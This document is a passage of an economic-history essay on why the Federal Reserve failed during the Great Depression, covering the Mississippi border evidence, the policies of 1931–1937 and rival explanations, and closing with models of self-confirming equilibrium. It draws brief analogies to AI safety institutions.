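Most of these banks did not belong to the Federal Reserve System, but they kept accounts with larger city banks. The city banks could borrow from a Reserve Bank and lend them the cash, so Atlanta's lending could also reach small country banks.

To attribute a difference in failures to the Reserve Banks, Richardson and Troost have to show that the two halves of the state were otherwise alike. Banks on both sides lived under the same state law, and the state's examiners rotated among them. Farmers on both sides mainly grew cotton. The two Reserve Banks had also settled their policies years earlier, for reasons that had little to do with Mississippi. Richardson and Troost followed every bank in the state from July 1929 to the middle of 1933, with these results:

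| July to June | Suspended, Atlanta side (%) | Suspended, St. Louis side (%) | Closed for good, Atlanta side (%) | Closed for good, St. Louis side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 1930–31 | 14.2 | 39.5 | 7.1 | 18.6 |
| 1931–32 | 14.9 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| 1932–33 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| All four years | 38.7 | 59.2 | 26.8 | 34.4 |

A suspended bank closed to depositors for at least a day, and many suspended banks later reopened. In the year of the panic, about 86 percent of the banks on the Atlanta side did not suspend, compared with about 60 percent on the St. Louis side. The Atlanta side had done worse the year before, so its banks do not seem to have been stronger to begin with. The gap also appears among banks close to the border and remains after Richardson and Troost allow for each bank's cash, capital, size and age and for conditions in its county.

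The table also allows a test of the liquidationist view. If Atlanta had only kept hopeless banks alive a little longer, they should have failed in large numbers after the panic. The Atlanta side did have slightly more suspensions in 1931–32, but far too few to make up the difference, and after four years it had still lost a smaller share of its banks for good. Examiners also judged that 37 of the 67 banks that suspended on the St. Louis side during the panic had good assets. Atlanta's emergency loans were repaid, and it made a profit on them.

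Business also suffered less on the Atlanta side, where the number of wholesale firms fell by 18 percent between 1929 and 1933, compared with 35 percent on the St. Louis side. Wholesale trade fell most in counties where the panic had closed banks permanently.

Richardson and Troost acknowledge that their evidence comes from one farming state in one panic, and that nobody knows whether stopping the first wave of runs would have prevented the later ones. After July 1931 the two Reserve Banks lent on similar terms, so we cannot tell from the later waves how well Atlanta's approach would have worked against them. In the autumn of 1931 and early 1933, many banks had also made loans that their borrowers could not repay, and lending cash to the insolvent ones would not have made them solvent.

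Jalil (2012), in *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression*, objects that with only one state, something other than Fed policy could explain the result. He therefore compared counties within 50 miles of the Atlanta district's whole border, grouped into eleven pairs of neighboring areas. Fewer banks suspended on the Atlanta side in nine of the pairs in 1929, but in only six in each of the next two years. Three of the five exceptions in 1930 were in Tennessee, where Caldwell's collapse hit the Atlanta side directly. Combining all the pairs, Jalil estimates that the suspension rate was 11.8 percentage points lower on the Atlanta side by the end of 1930.

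Jalil's results support the finding, but Atlanta's advantage was more consistent in 1929, before the national panics began, than in 1930, when emergency lending should have mattered more. Some of that advantage may therefore come from conditions along the border that he could not measure.

### Why the system did not learn from Mississippi

The Board had much of the evidence in its files. Its staff used standard forms to record the date and cause of each suspension and examiners' opinions of the banks' assets. Richardson and Troost later used these forms together with bank directories. But there is no sign that anyone at the Fed compared failures on the two sides of the border, and the official theory gave them no reason to. An official who thought that a slump removes weak banks would have expected failures on both sides. He would probably have taken Atlanta's lower failure rate to mean that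 the weak banks there had not closed yet.

The contrast between the two policies was also hard to see. The St. Louis Fed did not publicize its opposition to emergency lending, and it had never had to act on that opposition because its district had not had a panic since the Fed was founded. Atlanta's success in Florida could seem like a local matter. Black could argue from experience when he supported Harrison in July 1930, but he was one of twelve in the conference and could not make another Reserve Bank lend.

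Some learning took place. In July 1931 the St. Louis Fed stopped opposing intervention, relaxed its collateral rules and began to lend more. Richardson and Troost do not attribute this change to the failures in Mississippi, so it is unclear whether the evidence had persuaded anyone. Franklin Roosevelt noticed the Atlanta Fed's views after he became president in 1933, and he appointed Black to head the Federal Reserve Board. By then the worst of the bank failures were over, and Roosevelt made the choice from outside the Federal Reserve System.

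### The higher discount rate of autumn 1931

In August 1931 Harrison asked the conference to consider authorizing its executive committee to make further purchases. Minutes published by the Federal Reserve (1931) record that he also reviewed the financial crisis in Austria, Hungary and Germany. In September the crisis forced Britain off the gold standard. Foreigners who feared that the United States would follow Britain exchanged their dollars for gold, while American depositors withdrew cash from their banks. In October the New York Reserve Bank raised its discount rate from 1.5 to 3.5 percent in two steps a week apart.

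This time hardly anyone in the system objected, including in New York. Friedman and Schwartz say officials agreed because they, like most of the public, put the gold standard and the dollar's value abroad ahead of conditions at home.

The rival theory allowed for a higher rate. Bagehot had recommended one when a country was losing gold, as long as the central bank kept lending freely at that rate. But a quantity theorist would have seen that banks were losing reserves both to foreigners who wanted gold and to Americans who wanted cash, and that each lost dollar of reserves could force banks to cut loans and deposits by several dollars. The Fed could have bought securities to replace the reserves. Historians disagree about whether it had enough gold to do so safely.

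Bank failures increased throughout the country that autumn. In April 1932, Harrison told his colleagues in New York that frightened banks would not have used extra reserves in 1931, so buying securities would have achieved little. He was right that frightened banks hold on to cash, but a bank that expects a run needs cash to survive it. If it cannot get enough from the Fed, it has to call in loans or sell bonds for whatever they will fetch. Harrison judged reserves by the new loans they would finance and gave little weight to the existing loans and deposits they might save.

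### The purchases of 1932

The Fed changed course in the spring of 1932. In April alone it bought $350 million of government securities, seven times as much as in the two-week trial of June 1930. Friedman and Schwartz attribute the change largely to pressure from Congress, which had also passed a law that appeared to give the Fed more freedom to expand credit. Harrison had helped design the program, but many Reserve Bank heads went along with it reluctantly.

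Purchases slowed over the summer, and by late July the Fed was buying at most $15 million a week. Wholesale prices began to rise in July and production in August. On August 4 Harrison told his colleagues that the program was complete. In September the senior officers in New York discussed when to sell some of the securities, and Harrison expressed concern about inflation after three years of falling prices.

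Harrison explained his reasons to his directors, according to the sources that Romer and Romer draw on. On May 12 he said that once banks' reserves were high enough, "we shall probably have done our part", and that if the banks did not use the money, that was another problem. On June 30 he said it had seemed best "not to use our ammunition" until banks and businesses were more likely to respond. On July 7 he saw no sense in buying securities merely to offset "currency hoarding".

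These standards made it hard for the program to succeed. Under them, the Fed had done its part and could stop if banks kept the new reserves. It also had reason to stop if depositors withdrew the money and hid it at home, because the purchases were then only supplying hoarders. Only a rise in lending would have counted as success, and frightened banks were unlikely to lend more within a few months. Harrison was also treating the Fed's original purpose, meeting depositors' demand for cash, as a misuse of its resources.

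A quantity theorist would have counted cash in people's hands as part of the money stock and bought securities to replace what the banks had lost. When prices and production began to rise, he would have seen a first sign of success and kept buying, as Snyder advised in September.

It is uncertain how much of the upturn the purchases caused. Prices started to rise three months after the large purchases began, sooner than Holbrook Working's findings would suggest, and business might have improved a little for other reasons. But if officials doubted that the purchases had worked, continuing them was the obvious way to find out. Because they stopped as the figures improved, both theories remained plausible when business failed to recover. Opponents could say that a billion dollars or so of purchases had failed, while supporters could say that the Fed had given up too early.

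Harrison's stated reasons may not fully explain the decision. He needed the other Reserve Banks' cooperation, many of them wanted to stop, and the program ended shortly after Congress adjourned. He may have been giving his directors respectable reasons for a decision he could no longer prevent. But he had proposed expansion in 1930, and two years later he was using arguments very similar to those Calkins and McDougal had used against him.

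### The reserve requirements of 1936 and 1937

By 1936 prices and output were rising again, and officials saw surplus reserves as the problem. Gold had poured in from abroad, and banks held far more reserves than the law required. The Banking Act of 1935 had given the Board power to change these requirements, and the Board doubled them in three steps, in August 1936, March 1937 and May 1937.

Officials believed that the excess reserves were mostly idle but could one day support a sudden rise in lending. In July 1936 the Board wrote that the reserves might "create an injurious credit expansion" and that it had decided to lock them up as a precaution. This was the same fear of speculation as in 1930, now applied to a recovery in which many Americans were still out of work. In 1937 officials also warned that more reserves could add to "existing inflationary tendencies".

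The Board checked whether banks could meet higher reserve requirements. *Did Doubling Reserve Requirements Cause the 1937-38 Recession* (Calomiris, Mason and Wheelock, 2022) describes a staff memorandum of January 1937 on the two remaining increases. The staff found that only 61 member banks, with about a fifth of member banks' assets, could not meet the new requirements just by moving money from accounts at other banks to the Fed. Those 61 had other assets they could sell easily, mainly government securities. The staff concluded that the Board could act with "definite assurance" that this would not stop the recovery.

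A severe recession began in 1937. In their 1963 monetary history, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Fed. They argued that banks had deliberately held extra reserves as a cushion after the panics of the early 1930s, and that when the Fed turned that cushion into required reserves, the banks cut lending to build a new one. This was the standard account of the recession for decades.

Later research has cast doubt on this argument. Calomiris, Mason and Wheelock first tested it in *Did Doubling Reserve Requirements Cause the Recession of 1937-1938* (2011) and concluded that the higher requirements did not determine how much banks wanted to hold in reserve. In the 2022 paper they compared loan growth between 1935 and 1937 at member banks and at similar banks outside the system, which did not have to meet the new requirements. They found no meaningful difference on average. Loans grew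 more slowly at member banks with few excess reserves, but those with large excess reserves tended to lend more, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

The national figures also suggest that banks were not rebuilding their cushions. If they had been, deposits should have fallen relative to reserves. Between March and June 1937, while the last two increases in reserve requirements took effect, deposits stayed at about $4.97 for each dollar of reserves, and by August they had risen to $5.12. Another study, summarized on a World Bank blog, also concludes that a central bank can raise reserve requirements without immediately affecting lending if banks already hold enough reserves to meet them.

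The authorities may still bear some blame for the recession. In December 1936 the Treasury began keeping incoming gold from adding to bank reserves, and several economists think this did more harm than the higher reserve requirements. Others blame tax increases or shocks to production. But the doubling of reserve requirements is now weak evidence that the Fed's beliefs did damage in 1937. The staff's forecast about the banks, made after looking at their balance sheets, appears to have been largely right.

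The episode is better evidence of how long the beliefs lasted. By 1937 Congress had reorganized the system, and many of those who had opposed Harrison in 1930 no longer set its policy. In the statements Romer and Romer quote from these years, officials no longer argue that the country has to suffer for past excess. But they still took low interest rates and idle reserves as signs that money was plentiful. Marriner Eccles, the Board's new head, told Congress in 1935 that "one cannot push a string", meaning that the Fed could not make people borrow.

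In December 1937, with the recession well under way, the Federal Open Market Committee described excess reserves as "abundant" and concluded that effective action would have to come from outside the Federal Reserve's monetary powers. Less than eighteen months earlier, officials had thought excess reserves so powerful that they had to be made unavailable before anyone borrowed them.

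## Other explanations of the Federal Reserve's failure

An institution can hold a wrong theory and still fail for another reason. Fed officials defended most of their decisions between 1929 and 1933 with their theory, but people also give respectable reasons for decisions they make out of weakness, fear or self-interest. Economic historians have blamed the loss of a leader, the gold standard, the profits of commercial banks, and the Fed's structure and inexperience. If one of these was the real cause, we can learn much less about wrong theories from the Fed.

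### The death of Benjamin Strong

Irving Fisher told Congress in 1935 that the Depression was severe because "Governor Strong had died and his policies died with him" (quoted in Wheelock). *Why Was Monetary Policy So Inept?* (Friedman and Schwartz 1965) defends a similar view. Strong's New York Reserve Bank led the system until 1928. During the panic of 1907 he had headed the bankers' committee that decided which institutions to rescue. He also knew that monetary policy works slowly, and in a letter to Adolph Miller he compared credit to tuberculosis, which he had, because a patient's imprudence may have no visible ill effects for weeks or months. Friedman and Schwartz infer that he would not have stopped buying securities just because business kept falling for a while. Two months before his death he wrote that in an emergency the New York Bank might have to act alone if the rest of the system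 hesitated.

Nobody inherited Strong's authority. Friedman and Schwartz describe his successor, George Harrison, as an excellent administrator who liked to see all sides of a question and reconcile opponents. The Board in Washington had no tradition of leading, and its salary of $12,000 a year, compared with Strong's $50,000, may have put off able candidates. The system added less than $100 million to its securities holdings in the first nine months of 1930, although it had bought $300 million in the much milder recession of 1927.

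Friedman and Schwartz admit that it "may seem farfetched" to explain a catastrophe by the characters of a few officials. They answer that bank runs set off chain reactions, so a few people can prevent a catastrophe with a modest effort at the start.

Wheelock finds Strong's views hard to determine. In 1923 Strong wrote that the Fed should keep the volume of money and credit reasonably stable, and someone who meant this would hardly have let the money stock fall by a quarter or more. But in 1926 he told a House committee that trying to stop a fall in prices "may do more harm than good" if credit policy had not caused the fall. He also thought the deflation of 1920 and 1921 had brought some benefits. His purchases in 1924 and 1927 are ambiguous too, because he wanted lower interest rates in New York partly to send gold to London and support the pound. The historian Elmus Wicker thinks these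 foreign aims explain the purchases, but Wheelock finds that domestic aims also mattered.

Strong's successors could also keep using his rule, which judged how easy money was by how much banks owed the Fed. From January 1930 to August 1931, New York City banks owed it only $8 million on average, so by his standard money was very easy. The economists Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer conclude that the Fed's feeble response needs no special explanation, since officials were applying Strong's strategy to a much deeper slump.

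Harrison's record also makes it harder to believe that New York knew better but was outvoted. Wicker finds that Harrison stopped asking for purchases once the New York banks owed the Fed nothing. This does not fit July 1930, when they owed nothing and he was still writing to his colleagues in favor of buying. But by September, weeks before the first banking panic, he was no longer pressing for more.

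The continuity argument is most convincing for the slump before the bank runs began. Strong's rule was a guide to recessions, and once depositors started to panic, he might have trusted his memory of the panic of 1907 instead. He might also have lost his influence by then, since many of his colleagues blamed his 1927 purchases for the stock market boom. The leadership thesis is largely compatible with the explanation from a wrong theory. On Friedman and Schwartz's account, Strong's death mattered so much because the people who gained power did not understand what was happening. An institution today faces a similar risk if it depends on one person whose judgment and standing would not pass to a successor.

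### The gold standard

In *Golden Fetters* (1992), the economic historian Barry Eichengreen argues that the gold standard limited what central banks could do. If one country created money faster than its neighbors, its interest rates would fall and investors would doubt that it could keep exchanging its currency for gold at the old price. They would move their gold elsewhere, and the central bank would have to reverse course. On this account, even officials with a perfect theory could not have done much on their own while the United States stayed on gold.

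The autumn of 1931 fits this account well. After Britain left the gold standard, the US gold stock fell by $727 million, or 15 percent, in six weeks. The law required the Reserve Banks to hold $40 in gold against every $100 of their notes and to cover the other $60 with gold or eligible paper, which did not include government securities. Because banks had been borrowing so little, the Reserve Banks had little eligible paper and had to use gold for much of the $60. Officials said they lacked the reserves to buy securities as a result. Between mid-September and late February, member banks lost 22 percent of their own reserves.

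Friedman and Schwartz reply that the system had enough gold, and that the Board could have suspended the requirements for a time. Timberlake agrees that the Board had this power and describes what the US Treasury did in the 1890s. The Treasury kept redeeming its paper currency while its gold fell from $311 million in 1890 to $126 million in June 1895, sold bonds to obtain more, and held $435 million by 1900. But the country also went through a recession and prices fell 10 percent, so the precedent is not entirely reassuring.

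The rule about eligible paper came from the real bills doctrine, so the doctrine helped create the shortage of usable gold. In February 1932 Congress let the Reserve Banks back their notes with government securities, and economists could use the securities purchases that followed to test Eichengreen's argument.

Hsieh and Romer (2006), in *Was the Federal Reserve Constrained by the Gold Standard*, found virtually no evidence that investors expected a devaluation when the Fed bought $1 billion of securities. They measured expectations using interest rates and forward exchange rates, which two parties agree on now for a trade some months later. If investors had seen a one-in-ten chance that the dollar would lose 40 percent of its value within three months, their expected loss would have been 4 percent. They would have wanted a discount of about that size on dollars for delivery in three months,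 after allowing for the difference between the two countries' interest rates. The financial press and the Fed's own records also contained little sign that people feared a devaluation.

*Was the Federal Reserve Fettered?* (Hsieh and Romer, 2001), an earlier version of the study, attributes the end of the purchases to a flawed model of how monetary policy works and to conflict among the twelve Reserve Banks. Ending them may have prolonged the Depression, which, according to VoxEU's *Comparing 1932 open market purchases and quantitative easing*, could have eased considerably earlier if the Fed had announced the program in advance and continued it for a full year.

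Hsieh and Romer's result is good evidence about the spring of 1932. It doesn't show what would have happened a few months earlier, when the old collateral rule still applied and Britain's departure from the gold standard had just frightened investors, or what would have happened if the Fed had bought several times as much. Gold did leave the country in 1932, and these losses, together with the public's withdrawals of cash and banks' repayments to the Fed, absorbed most of the money the Fed spent. Member banks' reserves rose by only $194 million.

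Some of the alarm about gold came from believers in the real bills doctrine. In January 1932 H. Parker Willis, who had helped to draft the Federal Reserve Act, wrote in a French financial publication that the Fed had turned to inflation and that gold might soon start leaving again. The head of the Bank of France cabled Harrison for an explanation. Harrison asked Senator Carter Glass to do something about Willis's "disturbing and alarming" articles.

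Wheelock finds no sign that Fed officials discussed following Britain off gold. Yet the economist Sebastian Edwards notes that economists generally consider leaving the gold standard in April 1933 the turning point of the Depression. Gold therefore did limit policy, but partly because officials and the public could not imagine giving it up. If Eichengreen is right, a safety body should worry about any commitment that its government will not reconsider, which today might be a race with a rival country.

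### The interests of the banks

Epstein and Ferguson (1984), in *Monetary Policy, Loan Liquidation, and Industrial Conflict*, think the Fed abandoned the 1932 purchases to protect bank profits. For two years, leading bankers had generally wanted loans and wages to fall. Late in 1931, rising interest rates reduced the value of banks' bonds and threatened many banks with insolvency, so bankers began to press the Fed to support bond prices. Russell Leffingwell, a partner at J. P. Morgan, became a leading lobbyist for the purchases, though he had held very different views a few months earlier.

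But banks had also been moving their money into short-term securities, which earned less as short-term interest rates fell during 1932. The Fed's statistics include negative rates for that October. By early 1933 some banks were refusing deposits because they lost money on them. Banks in Chicago and Boston held unusually large amounts of short-term securities, and the heads of those two Reserve Banks, James McDougal and Roy Young, were early critics of the program.

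Coelho and Santoni (1991), in *Regulatory Capture and the Monetary Contraction of 1932*, dispute the main link in this argument. According to Wheelock, their statistical tests suggest that the purchases did not reduce bank profits. They even doubt that the expansion ended, because the monetary base (currency plus bank reserves) continued to grow. Epstein and Ferguson answered with evidence that bankers at the time believed low interest rates were hurting them. This partly answers the objection, because bankers can put pressure on a central bank even when their complaint is mistaken.

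The timing fits Epstein and Ferguson's explanation less well. Their notes record that McDougal and Young opposed the program at a meeting on February 24 and 25, 1932, before the large purchases had begun. The two men may have foreseen the effect on earnings, but McDougal had already argued against purchases in July 1930, on other grounds. Epstein and Ferguson also report a regression in which the Fed responded to falling bank share prices but not to falling industrial production. They say they have only limited confidence in it and leave it out of their argument.

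Their archival work counts against explaining the Federal Reserve's actions in 1932 by its doctrines alone. Miller, who had championed the real bills doctrine, supported the purchases that April. Epstein and Ferguson read a memorandum Burgess wrote in February as a sign that he had given up the Riefler-Burgess doctrine, if he ever held it. Some officials could evidently set doctrine aside under enough pressure from Congress and the bankers.

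The economists Gary Anderson, William Shughart and Robert Tollison make the more extreme claim that the Fed let nonmember banks fail in order to enrich its members. They found that nonmember banks suffered larger losses in states with a representative on the House Banking Committee, which they take as evidence of political influence. Wheelock questions how the Fed could have done this, because it cannot choose which states receive the reserves it creates. Other evidence also fits poorly with a plan to enrich member banks. Nonmember banks made up a smaller share of suspensions in the early 1930s than in the 1920s, and those that suspended were twice as likely to reopen as suspended member banks. Shares in the large New York member banks also fell further than the stock market as a whole.

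Epstein and Ferguson's version is more plausible, at least as part of the reason the purchases stopped. A regulator should therefore be wary when it decides, on technical grounds, to drop a safeguard soon after the industry starts to feel the cost.

### Twelve banks that could refuse

Under the rules for joint purchases, a Reserve Bank that declined to take part only had to explain itself to the Board and to the chairman of the executive committee. Each Reserve Bank had to meet the gold requirement from its own reserves, so taking part used up its safety margin for the benefit of the whole country. Epstein and Ferguson think this made some Reserve Banks reluctant to keep buying in 1932, while New York feared the others' anger if it went ahead alone.

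The Board also delayed rate cuts. In late January 1930 the New York directors voted to cut their discount rate to 4 percent, and the Board rejected the cut on a tied vote. They tried again a week later, and the Board tied again. Friedman and Schwartz report that one member then changed his vote because he objected to defeating a motion by a tie, though he still opposed the cut. In April the Board rejected a cut to 3 percent, then approved it a week later.

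Friedman and Schwartz think the size of the committee also mattered, because twelve heads of independent institutions, who met occasionally and regarded one another as equals, found it easier to agree on inaction than to take responsibility for a large operation. In 1931 this structure blocked larger purchases. Eugene Meyer, the new head of the Board, tried to win approval for them through most of that year, with less vigorous support from Harrison, but the conference would not agree.

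But a more centralized system would have done better only if the people at the center had held better views. The Board stalled New York's rate cuts in early 1930. With more power, it might have stopped them altogether and prevented Atlanta from lending freely to banks in a panic. After 1935 the Board did have more power, but its officials still took idle reserves as proof that money was plentiful. Bordo and Prescott blame both the structure and the ideas for the errors of 1929 to 1933. That seems right, since the structure explains why the minority who wanted to act could not, but not why they were a minority.

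AI safety institutes and companies that rely on voluntary agreements may have the same weakness, because each party can opt out just when joint action becomes burdensome.

### A young institution in unusual times

In *Volatile Times and Persistent Conceptual Errors* (2013), the economist Charles Calomiris asks why the real bills doctrine survived. Part of his answer is that the Fed had little chance to learn. It opened in 1914, just after war broke out in Europe, and the economy, the banking system and the Fed's own tasks kept changing. On an index that Wheelock uses (1913 = 100), wholesale prices rose from 113 in January 1916 to 247 in May 1920, then fell to 138 by January 1922. Swings this large would have made it very hard to pick out the effect of a change in the discount rate.

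By 1929 the Fed had made large open market purchases in only two recessions, and business had recovered both times. Both the Riefler-Burgess doctrine and the quantity theory predicted this, so officials could not tell from the two episodes which was better.

Calomiris also suggests that the Fed learned more slowly because its approach had succeeded before. Letting credit rise and fall with trade had worked well to reduce seasonal swings in interest rates, but in a depression the same practice withdraws credit when the economy needs more.

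Friedman and Schwartz argue that officials did not need any knowledge that economists discovered later. Bagehot had already explained how to stop a bank run. In 1913, an Iowa businessman named Nathaniel French told Congress that the country could prevent another panic like that of 1907 with an elastic currency and pooled reserves that banks could use in time of need. As bank failures mounted, Congressman Adolph Sabath urged Meyer to make it easier for banks to borrow. When Meyer refused, Sabath wrote to him in January 1931 that "if ever there was an emergency, it is now".

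The experts were often slower than these laymen. Friedman and Schwartz single out Willis, O. M. W. Sprague and E. W. Kemmerer, three economists closely associated with the Federal Reserve Act. All three seem to have been so committed to the idea that the Fed had solved the problem of panics that they failed to recognize one, and more years of data might not have helped them.

Inexperience excuses much of the Fed's policy in the first year of the slump, when economists still disagreed about what a central bank could do, but much less of its response to the bank runs, which it existed to stop and which earlier writers had described in detail. If Calomiris is right, a young AI safety body should fear that early success at one task will make it confident in a theory it has barely tested on others.

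### How far economic historians agree

There is wide agreement about the damage the monetary contraction did. O'Sullivan (2021), in *History as Heresy*, describes a "remarkable agreement" among prominent economists and economic historians on the account that Friedman and Schwartz published in 1963. That account helped to justify the huge sums that central banks supplied in 2008 and 2020. O'Sullivan calls it an orthodoxy and wants historians to question it.

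The agreement is also fairly recent. In 1976 the economic historian Peter Temin still argued that money had not been tight between the 1929 crash and Britain's departure from gold in 1931, because short-term interest rates, one of the Fed's own gauges, had not risen. By 1989 he had concluded that tight money in 1928 and 1929 had contributed to the Depression.

Historians agree much less about why the Fed acted as it did. Wheelock doubted in 1992 that there was a single cause. He gave most weight to officials' devotion to the gold standard and the misleading indicators they used to judge monetary conditions, and some to Strong's death and pressure from the banks. Hsieh and Romer's later work strengthens the case that officials acted on a mistaken theory in 1932, although it also points to conflict within the Federal Reserve System. The opponents' letters support the same explanation for 1930.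 In the autumn of 1931, however, gold may have been enough to produce the same policy, whatever officials believed about credit.

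## How a wrong theory can keep producing evidence in its favour

Most Fed officials kept their theory through the bad news of 1930 because it had led them to expect bad news. An honest and careful reader of the same figures could have kept it for the same reason.

### Evidence that fits both theories

Bayes' rule tells us how far a new observation should shift our confidence from one theory to another. In its odds form it is

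odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival theory is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds between the two theories unchanged.

A hypothetical official is weighing two explanations of the slump. The excess theory is that past excess must run its course, and the money theory is that the money supply is collapsing. He puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the excess theory. If, under both theories, another month of depression has a probability of 0.9 as long as the Fed does nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and his odds are still 9 to 1 after one bad month or thirty-six. These numbers and those below are illustrative.

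The theories disagree about what would happen if the Fed bought securities on a large scale for many months. Suppose that such purchases bring recovery with a probability of 0.1 on the excess theory and 0.7 on the money theory:

| What the official sees | Probability, excess theory | Probability, money theory | Odds for the excess theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchases, depression continues | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 |
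| Sustained purchases, recovery | 0.1 | 0.7 | 9 to 7 |
| Sustained purchases, no recovery | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27 to 1 |

One recovery after purchases cuts his confidence in the excess theory from 90 percent to 56 percent. A second would cut it to about 16 percent.

A trial can also mislead. Even if the money theory is true, purchases fail three times in ten, and a failure raises the odds for the excess theory to 27 to 1. Purchases as small and brief as those of June 1930 are not a real trial, because both theories predict that they will have little effect. The likelihood ratio for their failure is therefore close to 1, and an official who mistakes them for a sustained program triples his odds for the excess theory when he should barely change them.

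His refusal to try purchases can be sensible. By his own odds, they would bring recovery with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16, compared with 0.1 if the Fed does nothing. If he also fears that purchases will set off new speculation, six percentage points may not seem worth the risk. So he does nothing, sees another bad month and has no reason to change his mind. In this example, he can learn only if he or someone else acts differently, as the Atlanta Fed did when it lent in Mississippi.

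### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it for games with several players. Each player does what is best given his beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they all play this way, but may be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently. A single institution is in such an equilibrium when its action is the best one given its belief and the belief fits everything the action reveals.

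Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, imagine an international agency that sets policy for two countries. Both grant monopolies to a foreign investor, and each country's deal is worth three units to the country and the investor together. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other, leaving the first with nothing. The agency's economists conclude from these accurate figures that a country needs to grant monopolies. But if both countries refused at once, the investor would still invest because it would have nowhere better to go, and each deal would be worth four units. The economists never see this because the two countries never refuse together.

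Acting on a wrong theory sometimes exposes the error. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, a ruler taxes farmers heavily only in wartime. An economist notices that the heavy tax brings in four times as much revenue and recommends it for every year. The farmers then eat their corn instead of planting it, revenue falls to zero and the ruler discovers the mistake. An institution that wrongly believes in a policy will adopt it and see the results, but it will never try a policy it wrongly thinks useless. When decision makers are patient enough to experiment, however, Fudenberg and Levine find that errors exposed this way can do more harm than errors that stay hidden.

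The Fed's later history fits this pattern fairly well. Romer and Romer argue that undue pessimism about monetary policy has done more damage there than overconfidence. In the mid-1960s officials thought they could keep unemployment low for good by accepting a little inflation, and by the mid-1970s events had discredited the idea. The pessimistic belief that replaced it was harder to refute. When inflation did not fall in the mild recession of 1969 and 1970, the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, concluded that even much higher unemployment would hardly slow it. In May 1971 a staff economist told policymakers of "something like a 4 per cent floor on the rate of inflation". As in 1930, officials had treated a weak test of monetary policy as a strong one. They did not keep money tight long enough to find out whether the floor existed. Inflation came down in the early 1980s, after Paul Volcker's Fed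 did.

### A wrong model that forecasts well

The economist Thomas Sargent used self-confirming equilibrium to explain how American inflation rose in the first place. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a simple version of his model, to which the numbers here are an illustrative addition. Suppose that, in percent,

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Only surprise inflation lowers unemployment, and the public comes to expect whatever rate the government aims at. If the government aims at 3 percent, chance events push actual inflation a little above or below that, while expected inflation stays at 3. The data then scatter around the line

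unemployment = 7.5 − 0.5 × inflation

A government that overlooks expectations will estimate this line correctly and conclude that zero inflation would mean 7.5 percent unemployment. Suppose it wants to minimize the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. On its line, the sum is lowest at 3 percent inflation and 6 percent unemployment, where it is 3² + 6² = 45. At zero inflation it is about 56. But once the public expected stable prices, unemployment would return to 6 percent, and the sum at zero inflation would be 36. The government rejects this better policy because its forecast for zero inflation is wrong, even though its forecasts for the policy it follows are right on average.

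A correct theory might not be enough to change the outcome. In this model, a government that understood expectations but took them as given whenever it set policy would also choose 3 percent inflation. To do better, it would have to commit to low inflation in advance. Theory matters more in other versions of the model. Sargent and Söderström (2000), in *The conquest of American inflation*, show that a government that estimates the relation in the other direction, explaining inflation by unemployment, sees a more tempting trade-off and chooses even higher inflation.

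Sargent (2008) explains that such errors matter more for governments than for households, because a household can safely hold false views about policies it will never choose, but a government sets policy by comparing options it has not tried. He sees the same problem in the history of metal money. While gold or silver kept prices steady, people had little data on how the money supply affects prices. They learned this only after some unusual policies made both the money supply and prices vary.

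An institution can also escape a bad policy without correcting its theory. Sargent and Söderström simulated a government that gives more weight to recent data than to old. Inflation began near 5 percent. Then a run of chance events made the trade-off between inflation and unemployment seem to vanish, and the government cut inflation almost to zero. Inflation stayed low for a long time before creeping back up. As Sargent explains, the government could discover that it had no trade-off to exploit only by wrongly concluding that inflation and unemployment were unrelated. When the relation reappeared in the data, the government was tempted to exploit it again. This is only one account of how American inflation fell, and in another, officials learned the correct theory. But it is a reason not to treat a change of policy as proof that officials have changed their theory. The Fed probably made its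 1932 purchases without changing its theory.

### When the true theory is not among the options

The official in the first example gave the money theory one chance in ten. An official who has never considered the theory gives it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. Esponda and Pouzo's Berk-Nash equilibrium covers this case, in which every model the institution considers is wrong.

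Their definition needs a measure of how badly a model fits. For a single decision maker with no private information, it is

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) Σᵧ Q(y | x) ln [ Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ]

Here x is an action, y is an outcome, and σ(x) is the share of the time that the institution takes action x. Q(y | x) is the true probability of the outcome after that action, and Q_θ(y | x) is its probability according to model θ. The formula averages the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities over the outcomes of each action, and weights the result by how often the institution takes that action. K is zero if the model is right about every action the institution takes, and positive otherwise.

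In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the institution's policy σ is the best one given its belief, and it gives weight only to the models with the lowest K among those it considers. Bayesian updating moves its belief toward these models as data accumulate. An action the institution never takes has σ(x) = 0 and drops out of the sum, so a model can be completely wrong about that action without fitting any worse.

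Even plenty of experimenting may not help when every model under consideration is wrong. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises or criticizes a student after each performance. The performances are pure luck, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one. If the instructor criticizes every below-average performance and praises every above-average one, the next performance will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations better after criticism and worse by the same amount after praise. She has tried both methods and kept accurate records, but she does not allow for luck, so she concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. In equilibrium she criticizes even some performances that were slightly above average.

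Her records include evidence against her model, which predicts equal improvement after the same criticism, because very bad performances improve more than slightly bad ones. But she compares her model only with others of the same kind, and those fit worse. Fed officials similarly made a deeper slump fit their theory by taking it as a sign of greater excess.

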